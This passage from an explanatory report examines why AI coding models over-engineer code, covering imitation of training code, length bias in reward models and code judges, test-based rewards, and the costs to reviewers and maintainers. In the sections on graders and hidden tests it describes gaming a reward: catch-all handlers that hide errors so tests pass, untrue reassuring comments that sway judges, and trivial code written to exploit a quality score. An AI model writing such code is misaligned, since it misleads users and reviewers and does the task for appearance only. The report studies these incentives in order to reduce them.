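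Agents' programs are far more verbose than the human-written projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured. Even the projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars average less than half the agents' verbosity score. This is evidence against the idea that models reproduce typical public code, but the projects aren't a random sample of training data, which also includes abandoned work and tutorials.

A model could also exaggerate a habit that is common in its training code. If 60% of the training functions that read a file do so inside a `try` block, a model that always chooses the most likely next step would write the block every time. Researchers could check this in a base model by comparing its most likely answer with many random samples, about 60% of which should contain the block.

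Differences between models are harder to explain with this hypothesis. GPT-5.2 Codex's programs were much more verbose than GPT-5.5's, although OpenAI made both models. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, but the two models probably learned from much of the same public code, so the difference is more likely to come from later training or from how the company selected the code.

A more flexible version of the hypothesis is that models have learned several styles and choose one from cues in the prompt. "Write a function that totals a column" could come from an analyst or a bank, and a model that wrongly assumes a bank will write code for a project that doesn't exist. Two results fit this version. In the Java study, one sentence about design doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's median number of classes. Orlanski and colleagues found that a prompt against wasteful patterns cut verbosity by 28% to 36%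 in three OpenAI models. Neither study varied the stated size of the job, though. A direct test would give models the same task described as a throwaway script, as part of a shared library, and with no description, then check whether the code written without a description is more like the script or the library code.

### An experiment that would decide

The method that Improta and colleagues used for faults would also work for layers of abstraction. Researchers would prepare two versions of the same training set. One would keep its single-use interfaces, factories and settings classes. In the other, they would rewrite the code without those layers and test that it still behaved the same way. They would train one copy of a base model on each version, then give both copies identical training on instructions, preferences and tests.

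After each stage, the researchers would count the unrequested layers and settings that each model adds to small Java and Python tasks. If the model trained on layered code adds more both before and after the later training, imitation explains at least part of the excess. If the gap disappears, later training matters more. If both models write plain code at first and over-engineer by the end, the excess came from later training.

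The two copies would share their original pretraining, which could hide some of the effect. Pretraining small models from scratch would be a stronger test, but a university could easily run the version with shared pretraining, since Improta and colleagues' training runs each took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards.

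## The claim that raters, model judges and tests reward elaborate code

The people, models and automated tests that grade a model's answers after pretraining may favour elaborate code. If they do, the model could learn to over-engineer even if most of the public code it imitates is plain. There is clear evidence that graders of chat answers tend to have length bias, a preference for the longer of two equally good answers. The evidence about graders of code is weaker and sometimes suggests the opposite. Tests raise a separate problem, because a program that passes them earns the full reward however many needless lines it contains.

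### A small model of length bias

Suppose a grader scores answers like this, with length in lines:

```
score = quality + b × length
```

Here b is the points the grader adds for each line. The longer answer wins whenever b times its extra lines exceeds its loss in quality. Suppose the true quality of the six-line CSV function is 8 out of 10 and that of the fifty-line one is 7.5. With b at 0.02, the short function scores 8 + 0.12 = 8.12 and the long one scores 7.5 + 1 = 8.50, so the worse function wins. With b at 0.01, the short one wins by 8.06 to 8.00.

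A small bias has a larger effect when developers use the score to choose among many answers. Suppose b is 0.02 and a model's answers to one request vary in length with a standard deviation of 20 lines and in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that length and quality are unrelated and normally distributed. The table shows how the highest-scoring answer compares, on average, with a typical one.

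| Answers to choose from | Extra lines | Extra quality | Extra lines if all answers are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 21 |
| 16 | 13 | 1.6 | 35 |
| 64 | 17 | 2.2 | 47 |

The grader's bias is the same in every row, but the winning answer gets longer as the number of candidates grows. In the last column, the task is so easy that every answer is equally good, so the scores differ only because of length and the longest answer always wins. If real graders behaved like this, they would cause the most padding on the easiest tasks.

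Training on the score can go further. Developers usually maximize the score minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the model that maximizes this objective in the example writes answers that are b × 20² ÷ λ lines longer on average. That is 16 lines when λ is 0.5 and 80 when it is 0.1. The same formula would raise quality by 10 points when λ is 0.1, which is impossible on a ten-point scale, whereas program length has no upper limit.

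In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) selected programs using a different imperfect score, based partly on how many faults a code checker found. With two of Google's Gemma models, selecting from more samples lowered the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

### Length bias in chat models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's small Llama models on three kinds of preference data: people's comparisons of answers to general questions, StackExchange users' votes on technical answers, and conversational replies that a model had deliberately written to be better or worse. In each case, a reward model graded the Llama models' answers.

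The answers got longer every time. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured the gain within each group.

| Data | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Conversations | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |

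Technical answers are the closest to code of the answer types compared, and length explained a smaller share of their gain than it did for the others. But they were already near the maximum length before training and had little room to grow, so this is only weak evidence that length matters less on technical subjects.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for reaching a target length. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on general questions, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On technical questions the figures were 59% and 58%. The stand-in raters may have been biased toward length, so the experiment can't show that the longer answers were better. But picking the longest of eight answers won only 48% of the comparisons on general questions, so the raters didn't reward length regardless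 of content.

When the data was balanced so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the reward model lost its length bias on general questions, but its accuracy on them fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%.

Model judges also favor detailed answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the opponent model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

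They corrected for this by fitting a formula to the judge's past decisions:

```
log-odds of a win = strength of the model + effect of the length difference + difficulty of the request
```

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The length effect levels off for very large differences in length. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length effect to zero. For instance, if a model's strength contributes −0.4 and its extra length +0.8, the total is +0.4 and the model wins about 60% of the time. Without the length effect, it wins about 40%.

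After the correction, the concise version won 41.9% of comparisons and the detailed version won 51.6%. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length bias has persisted since then. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between an answer's length and its reward, in models it describes as trained to have no length bias. Some of that correlation may be justified, because people often want detailed answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the answers people chose were generally longer than those they rejected, but cautioned against explaining the choices by length alone.

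Correcting a grader's preference for length too strongly makes it undervalue longer answers that people prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on requests where people favoured the longer answer.

### Model judges of code

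In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial changes to a program could sway model judges asked whether it was correct. They collected 200 beginner contest problems for each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. They removed the original comments, then made six kinds of change that didn't affect the program's behaviour. Six models judged whether each solution was correct without running it.

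The table shows GPT-4o's results on Java, where the study found GPT-4o's largest drop.

| Change to the code | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 63.3% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 91.8% | 51.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 87.0% | 59.0% |
| Comment implying a beginner author | 80.1% | 67.3% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 59.8% | 78.5% |
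| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 84.8% | 55.8% |
| One unused function added | 81.5% | 58.8% |

The drop of 26.7 percentage points came from comments that described the wrong task. False comments can therefore make a judge reject working code, which is a different fault from favouring long code. The comment declaring the code correct is more relevant to verbosity, and it made every judge more lenient. LLaMA-3.1-70B accepted 83.3% of correct Python programs with this comment, compared with 49.0% without it. A model trained on such grades could learn to add reassuring comments, whether or not they were true.

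Renaming variables to 24 random letters made the judges more lenient in 80% of cases. The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Python programs whose variable names had between 1 and 48 letters. When the names had two or more letters, it accepted more programs, both correct and incorrect, than with the original names, and longer names strengthened the effect. The names were meaningless, so they can't have made the code clearer.

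The experiment closest to over-engineering added functions that the program never called. Adding one had no consistent effect. In Python, it raised Gemini's acceptance of correct programs by 1.9 percentage points but lowered GPT-4o's by 7. Adding eight made programs about six times as long and raised Gemini's acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 89.3%, and of incorrect programs from 36.5% to 53%.

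Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of looking complex. Telling Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced the average shift but didn't remove it. The judges never chose between two working programs, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer the longer one.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to a task in writing code, repairing it or generating tests. They used 5,352 such pairs, leaving the code unchanged and attaching a short note about each answer. They report accuracy, but their figures also show how often the judge chose the first answer. These are the results for the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code writing.

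| Note about the first answer | Chosen when right | Chosen when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30% | 28% |
| Detailed step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 68% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 87% | 83% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93% | 92% |

Calling an answer "extended, highly detailed" halved its chance of winning. The other two judges, a second Qwen model and one of OpenAI's GPT models, also chose answers with that note less often. This is some evidence against assuming that length bias in chat carries over to code, but it is limited. The notes described the answers without making them longer, and the rival answer's note called it "concise, to-the-point", which sounds like praise. A judge could mark down an answer for being called long and still be swayed by real extra code, as Gemini was.

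### What programmers choose

A model judge's bias matters less if programmers share it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences of programmers with those of 13 model judges. It uses real choices programmers made in three settings, with about 500 pairs of answers from each: completions that appear as someone types, coding questions on Chatbot Arena, and requested edits to existing code. A model scored which answer in each pair was better on traits such as conciseness, explicitness and generality. The paper uses these scores to calculate how much weight the programmers and each judge gave each trait.

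In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations of code, while people favoured shorter ones. GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Skywork Critic all gave explanation significantly more weight than people did. This is a bias towards length in the text around the code, not in the code itself. For completions, o3-mini and a small reward model gave generality significantly more weight than people did. The paper illustrates generality by contrasting `load(path, fmt)`, which can read several formats, with `load_csv(path)`. The same preference would favour `LoaderFactory` over the six-line CSV function.

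For edits, people gave more weight than most model judges to explicit, well-documented code. The paper's example of this trait is a line with a descriptive variable name under the comment "Count active users". The trait therefore combines a useful name with a comment that restates the code. The result fits Börstler and Paech's finding that people rate commented code as more readable regardless of the quality of the comments.

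The study compared 30 traits across 13 judges and found 35 significant differences in 390 comparisons. About 20 would be expected by chance, so the results for generality could be due to chance. None of the 35 concerned conciseness or the traits for error handling in completions and edits. The study also compares weights, so it can't show how often the longer or more heavily commented program won.

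The study may understate the judges' length bias because its prompts told them to ignore length, an instruction that a reward model in training doesn't get. The study tested only two reward models, both small and general-purpose, so its results may not apply to the ones that laboratories use to train coding models.

Human choices are also an imperfect guide to good code. The completions that Mittal and colleagues used came from Copilot Arena, a code editor extension in which a programmer votes by accepting one of two suggestions with a keystroke (*Copilot Arena*, 2025). The two suggestions typically differed by only five lines, which leaves little room for needless classes. A programmer choosing in the middle of other work also has little time to notice a harmful fallback.

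Even a preferred suggestion may not save the programmer time. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers finished tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. The difference in acceptance rates could be chance, but the rates didn't reflect the time saved.

### The argument from hidden tests

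Tests have no taste for long code, but they can still encourage it. In reinforcement learning on tests, a model often earns a reward of 1 if its program passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. One missed edge case therefore loses the whole reward. Suppose a guard has a probability p of turning a failure into a pass. Its expected value is:

```
with no cost for extra code:   p
with a cost of c per guard:    p − c
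```

Without a penalty on size, any guard with a positive chance of mattering is worth adding. Suppose that a check for a missing column has an 8% chance of deciding the result, treating a blank cell as zero has a 5% chance, and converting an unusual type of file path has a 0.4% chance. All three are worth adding without a penalty, but a penalty of 0.01 per guard rules out the file path conversion. It still leaves the guard that treats a blank cell as zero, which could conceal a missing amount in a payments file. A penalty on size removes guards that are unlikely to matter, but it doesn't separate harmful guards from useful ones.

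The reward also covers the whole program, so it doesn't show which guard helped. Suppose there are ten plausible guards for a task, and the tests require one that the model can't identify. Attempts with two guards will include the right one 20% of the time, compared with 80% for attempts with eight. Training will strengthen the habit of adding eight guards, although at least seven are useless on any given task. Each guard adds 0.1 to the expected reward, so a penalty c per guard again removes the incentive once c is above 0.1.

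All-or-nothing rewards can also encourage handlers that hide errors, because a crash and a wrong answer both earn zero. If a test uses an empty file and expects a total of 0, code that crashes on the file will fail, while code with a catch-all handler that returns 0 will pass. Such a handler can lower the reward only if a test expects an error.

But a strict check may reject valid input, as the one in cron-utils did, and fail a test that the plain code would have passed. If the probability of that is q, the guard is worth p − q − c. The argument works best for guards that don't affect ordinary inputs. It doesn't explain factories or narrating comments. These almost never change a test result, so tests give the model little reason to add or remove them.

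Two earlier results fit the argument. Zhu and colleagues' small model made larger edits when its reward ignored edit size, and more successful agents tended to leave more unneeded code on DeepSWE, though not on SWE-bench Verified. Neither result measures guards separately. A more direct experiment would count the guards in a model's code on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning on tests.

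Kadam, who reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, also points to a more technical cause. GRPO is a common method of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and Liu and colleagues found a flaw in it that makes responses longer, especially wrong ones. But a longer response doesn't necessarily contain longer code, because it can include pages of reasoning as well as the program. Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

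### From a biased grader to verbose code

For length bias to explain over-engineering, several things have to be true in turn.

| Step | Evidence from prose | Evidence from code |
|---|---|---|
| People choose longer answers | Preferred answers are generally longer | Mixed: shorter explanations in chat, but more explicit code in edits |
| Graders give longer answers higher scores | Strong, for both reward models and model judges | Depends on the judge and the kind of extra code |
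| Training on those scores lengthens answers | Singhal and colleagues showed it in three settings | Some rewards lengthen answers, but the link to a biased grader is missing |
| The added length is needless code | Doesn't apply | Not established |

The training step matters most, because a judge's bias can't affect a model that never trains on its scores, but it has been shown only for prose. Kadam's review does show that training can change the style of code to suit a grader. When researchers rewarded a single automatic measure of quality, some models learned to write trivial code. This was the opposite of over-engineering, but it came from the same process of exploiting an imperfect score.

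A grader's preference for detail can also lengthen the explanation instead of the code. A chat answer about the CSV function includes both, so three more paragraphs under the same six lines of code could satisfy the grader. A coding agent submits a patch, where comments may be the only place for an explanation. Researchers could test whether a preference for long explanations carries over into comments by training a model on graded chat answers, then counting the comments in its patches.

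Researchers could also measure length bias in code directly by having programmers and reward models compare pairs of programs with identical behaviour, such as a plain function and the same function with narrating comments, an unused class or a redundant check. If neither group favoured the longer version, length bias would be an unlikely cause of elaborate code. If only the reward models favoured it, developers could correct them without going against programmers' preferences.

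The kinds of excess in real code are another clue to its cause. A general preference for length should produce comments, classes and defensive checks alike, while hidden tests should produce mainly checks. In Zhu and colleagues' moderately oversized repairs, added checks far outnumbered rewritten data flow. This fits the explanation that tests encourage the excess, though raters who like careful code might encourage the same checks. The study's measure ignored comments, so it can't show whether they increased too.

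## What excess code costs reviewers, maintainers and operators

Excess code takes time to review and to change later, and it can make a program more expensive to run. Few studies measure these effects for excess code alone. Most compare AI-written code as a whole with human-written code, so their figures also include the effects of faults and of the extra changes that people submit when code is quick to write.

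### Patches that pass the tests but not a review

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, had four maintainers of three widely used Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five models for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR took the bugs from SWE-bench Verified so that it could compare the maintainers' decisions with the results of the benchmark's tests.

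The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by the projects' own developers, without knowing which patches came from people. They would have accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had already merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

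The study can't show how often maintainers rejected a patch because of excess code. They could choose faulty core behaviour, damage to other code, or poor code quality as the reason. Poor code quality covers both verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards, so a badly named variable and an unwanted class fall into the same category. METR reports that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. GPT-5 also had the largest excess among the twelve models in the table of small bug repairs, which suggests that over-editing was part of the problem.

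METR removed leftover debugging files before the reviews, so the maintainers saw less clutter than the models produced. But the models had only one attempt, whereas developers can revise their code after a reviewer comments. Complaints about length are often easy to fix on a second attempt, and METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

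### The reasons maintainers give

Studies of real projects look at pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before merging. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read the discussions of 306 rejected bug fixes written by four coding agents. They found 14 reasons for rejection, none of which was length or over-engineering.

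| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected fixes |
|---|---|
| No clear reason | 49.3% |
| Nobody responded for a set period | 17.3% |
| The agent failed or became unreachable | 7.5% |
| The build or automated tests failed | 6.9% |
| Another change replaced the fix | 5.9% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 5.6% |
| The maintainers preferred another approach | 2.6% |
| Eight other reasons | 4.9% |

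*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests of all kinds. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them, the project's workflow was the cause in 31.2% (for example, a duplicate submission), and 33.1% had no visible explanation. The study had no category for excess code.

These results don't show that maintainers tolerate excess code. A maintainer who receives 300 lines for a small bug may close the request without comment, and it would then be counted in the largest row of the table. Excess code could also explain some of the cases where maintainers preferred another approach. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) does report objections to size or complexity, which it describes as less common in security changes than in AI-written changes generally.

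Reviewers also spend time on changes they reject. The fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues classified as having implementation problems had a median of 103 changed lines, and a careful reviewer would have to read them all before rejecting the fix.

Most of the low-value AI contributions that maintainers call "slop" are short. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose titles or labels used this word or a similar one. It found 1,786 in 76 projects, with a median of 33 added lines and two deleted lines. Only about 5% added more than 1,250 lines. Two projects supplied 42% of the sample, so the median may reflect their habits. Even so, the number of worthless changes seems to burden these maintainers more than the length of each one.

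### A doubled load on each reviewer

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that aimed to use AI to double its merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, individual developers produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests and changed about 2.2 times as many lines, so most of the extra lines came from more pull requests rather than longer ones. The additional pull requests contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, so some of the growth in length was probably useful work.

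The company coped by reviewing less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. The comparison adjusts for size, so length can't explain the delay, and the extra time needed to read longer changes adds to it. The AI-written changes received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

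Part of the delay could come from distrust. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. They were less willing when an AI had written it, and the gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing its behaviour. For refactoring, 146 people were less willing to accept the AI's change and 21 were more willing. Removing excess code is refactoring, so developers may be most reluctant to accept changes in which an agent cleans up its own work.

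He et al. found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier work, and no sign that AI-written changes led to more bug fixes in the following two weeks. Needless abstractions make code harder to change but don't break anything, so these measures would miss them.

### A year of AI-written C++

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, compares AI-written and human-written code in working products. It analyses 3.52 million code changes submitted between April 2025 and April 2026 at an unnamed large technology company. The changes were in many languages, but the quality comparisons cover 10.46 million lines of C++.

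The company's tools recorded who or what produced each byte of code as it was written, so the researchers didn't have to guess the source from the code's style. They split the warnings from automatic code checkers between AI and people according to how much of the flagged code each had written. To compare the use of computing resources, they took about 25,000 functions written mostly by AI and about 12,000 written mostly by people, then matched about 6,000 from each group by how heavily developers had edited them.

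| Measure | AI-written code relative to human-written code |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block submission until resolved | 1.92 |
| Review comments | 1.39 |
| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Faults found by checkers that run the code | about 1.3 |
| Reverts after submission | about 0.9 |
| Warnings about copying and memory allocation | 1.39 |
| Warnings about interfaces and coupling | 1.15 |
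| Warnings about dead, redundant or unused code | 0.97 |
| Warnings about correctness and safety | 0.94 |

Tran and colleagues describe the review and reliability figures as unadjusted, and the AI-written changes were much larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33 for human-written ones. They were 2.7 times as long and drew 1.39 times as many comments, so length alone could account for the extra review. The added length isn't necessarily excess code. The median share of new code was 83% in AI-written changes and 60% in human-written ones, which suggests that developers used AI more for new features.

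The checkers found little evidence that AI-written C++ contains more useless code. Dead, redundant or unused code was about as common in both groups, and warnings about tangled control flow were slightly rarer in the AI-written code. The median AI-written function was shorter, at 11 lines against 15, and just as complex. The warnings about interfaces and coupling have little to do with needless layers, since almost 99% of them came from two rules about header files (files that share declarations across a C++ program).

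AI-written code was verbose in one way, using about twice as many explicit loops and fewer calls to standard libraries. Tran and colleagues describe the drop in library calls as 30–40%, but their table gives a ratio of about 0.4, which would be a drop of 60%. They suspect the models didn't know the company's own code. Annie Vella, an engineer interviewed for LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), points out that people also rewrite code they don't know exists, but they can ask a colleague.

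Some of the inefficiency comes from small mistakes inside loops like this one:

```cpp
std::vector<std::string> names;
for (const User& user : users) {
  std::string name = user.name();
  names.push_back(name);
}
```

The last statement copies each name into the list, and the program then discards the original. Writing `names.push_back(std::move(name))` moves the original into the list instead. Missing moves like this caused just over half of the copying and allocation warnings. The fix makes the line longer, so shorter code isn't always more efficient.

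The study's "5–8% increase in compute resource consumption" combines two results. Over the year, median compute use grew to 1.31 times its starting level in the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times in the human-written ones, a difference of about 5%. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 times and 1.25 times respectively, a difference of about 8%. These figures compare growth in two sets of functions that did different jobs, so they don't show that an AI-written function uses 5% more computing power than a human-written one for the same task.

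The cost to the whole company also depends on how much of its computing the AI-heavy functions do. If they account for a fifth of it, a 5% increase in their cost adds 1% to the total, which could be a large sum for a company whose products serve billions of people. More review may not prevent the increase. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between a review's duration or number of revisions and whether inefficient code got through, although in a small experiment targeted feedback led models to write somewhat more efficient functions.

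### Paying for a line more than once

Excess code also raises a team's bill for using models. Providers usually charge for each token a model reads and more for each token it writes, so a surplus line costs money when the model writes it and again whenever an agent reads the file. At every step of a session, the agent resends the conversation so far to the model, so a file it opened once keeps adding to the bill.

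Prices differ between models and change often, so this example uses assumed round figures. Writing costs $25 per million tokens, a first reading $5, and each repeat reading in the same session $0.50, because providers often discount text the model has just processed. Each line has ten tokens, and the agent takes 20 more steps after opening the file.

| Cost | Six-line CSV function | Fifty-line version |
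|---|---|---|
| Writing it once | 0.15 cents | 1.25 cents |
| One later session that reads it | 0.09 cents | 0.75 cents |
| Writing it, then ten such sessions | 1.05 cents | 8.75 cents |

By the second session, the fifty-line version has cost more to read than to write, though the sums are still tiny. If an agent reads 3,000 lines in a session and 600 of them are surplus, those 600 lines add nine cents to the bill, about as much as three seconds of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. If the surplus makes a person spend even one more minute on the change, that minute costs far more than the tokens.

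Actual bills are higher because agents do much more than read a few files. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers averaged about 44 pull requests each in that last month, so the spending came to roughly $19 per pull request. If excess code caused a fifth of it, that would be about $4 per pull request, equivalent to just over two minutes of the same reviewer's time. He and colleagues don't estimate that share, which could be much lower.

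Orlanski and colleagues found that when agents extended their own programs in SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage grew 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last. Padding probably explains only a small part of that rise.

In the same benchmark, verbosity rose from about 0.41 to 0.47 over a typical run, so the share of lines that the rules didn't flag fell from 0.59 to 0.53. If every flagged line were removable, the final program would be roughly 11% longer than if verbosity had stayed at 0.41. Padding present from the start raises the cost of every stage, but it doesn't explain why later stages cost more. Most of the 2.2-fold rise must therefore have other causes, such as the growing number of features.

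### Changing the code later

There is little evidence on how excess code affects human maintainers. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues that found no maintainability penalty when developers extended code others had written with AI help. The experiment tested AI-assisted code in general, so excess code in particular could still be harder to maintain.

Some programmers argue that length will stop mattering once agents do the maintenance. An agent doesn't get bored, and at the assumed prices it reads hundreds of unneeded lines for a few cents. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* gives this view some support, as it found that agents read a similar number of tokens in cleaner and messier versions of the same projects. However, a messy codebase isn't necessarily long, and the number of tokens read doesn't show whether the resulting change was correct.

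SlopCodeBench provides some evidence that shorter code does not make later work much easier for agents. When Orlanski and colleagues told three OpenAI models to avoid common kinds of excess, the models wrote programs with much less padding, but none of them passed more stages and each stage cost 11% to 25% more. If shorter code helped much, the benefit should have appeared as the programs grew. But following the instruction may have taken effort away from getting the programs right, and the runs lasted no more than eight stages, which may have been too few for any savings to appear.

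A better test would ask one agent to make the same change to two versions of a program that behave identically, one of them padded. Researchers could pad separate copies with comments, unused layers or duplicated code to learn which kinds of excess make the change harder.

Duplicated code is the kind of excess code most likely to matter, because it gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. The `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in SlopCodeBench repeats the same logic for seven flags. A change to that logic has to be made seven times, where a shared function would need it once. Suppose a later request changes how every flag handles a missing value, and an agent overlooks any given copy 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will leave at least one flag wrong about 13% of the time.

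Other problems remain whether a person or an agent maintains the code. A catch-all error handler that reports a total of zero still misleads the accountant, and an unnecessary copy of data still uses computing power every time the program runs. People also still have to approve much of the code. Even at the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end of the study, a person reviewed 68% of them.

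The argument is therefore strongest for harmless padding, such as a redundant comment or an unneeded variable, in code that no person will read. It is much weaker for duplicated logic and checks that change what a program does. A reviewer with little time should look for these two kinds of excess first.

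## Ways to get shorter and simpler code

People can reduce excess code through the request, feedback on a draft, clean-up after the model has finished, or the model's training. Adding a sentence to the request is the easiest method, and it works well for small repairs. Clean-up can remove more, but it breaks some working patches. Training can teach a model to make small edits without making it worse at programming, although the best evidence comes from small models and short functions.

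### Asking for small edits

Zhu and colleagues found that adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by about a third. Excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, with gains in 40 of the 50.

The models that over-edited most improved most. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4's excess fell from 0.39 to 0.23 and its pass rate rose from 72.3% to 81.0%. Claude Opus 4.7's excess was already low and fell only from 0.07 to 0.06. A few models did worse on the tests, including DeepSeek R1, whose pass rate fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

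The wording of the clause matters too. Zhu and colleagues tried four versions on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model.

| Instruction | Repairs that passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Write the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within a three-line budget | 79.3% | 0.024 |

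The pass rates differ by at most nine repairs out of 400, which could be chance, but the excess differs fivefold. The three-line limit suits these bugs because none of the known fixes touches more than two lines. A developer with a real bug doesn't know the size of the fix in advance, and the limit might lead a model to squeeze a five-line fix into three lines or leave part of it out.

These tasks also make preserving existing code look safer than it is. Zhu and colleagues planted each bug in a correct function, so it was always right to keep the rest of the code. In a real project, the code around a bug may also be faulty.

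The evidence that such instructions work is weaker for larger systems. Luo and colleagues sorted 28 repair systems by what their prompts said about patch size. Systems explicitly told to keep patches small changed 209% more lines than developers did, those with no instruction changed 191% more, and those whose prompts only hinted at small patches changed 50% more. The systems also differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Some builders may have added it because their patches were already too long.

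Turning on reasoning or choosing a larger model doesn't reliably help. Reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, but it left GPT-5.5's excess unchanged and increased its added complexity. In one family of open models, excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 in the version with 32 billion.

### Asking for plain programs

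A new program has no original code to preserve, so the instruction has to describe the faults to avoid. For example, Anthropic's prompting guide includes a sample instruction that forbids designing for hypothetical requirements. In the closest test of such advice, Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts on SlopCodeBench.

Their anti-slop prompt lists habits to minimize, including abnormal defensive checks, variables used only once, heavy nesting and comments "that a human wouldn't add". Their plan-first prompt has nearly the same list, plus instructions to plan before coding, write the simple solution first, cover all edge cases and then refactor. The table shows averages over whole runs.

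| Model | Prompt | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
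| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

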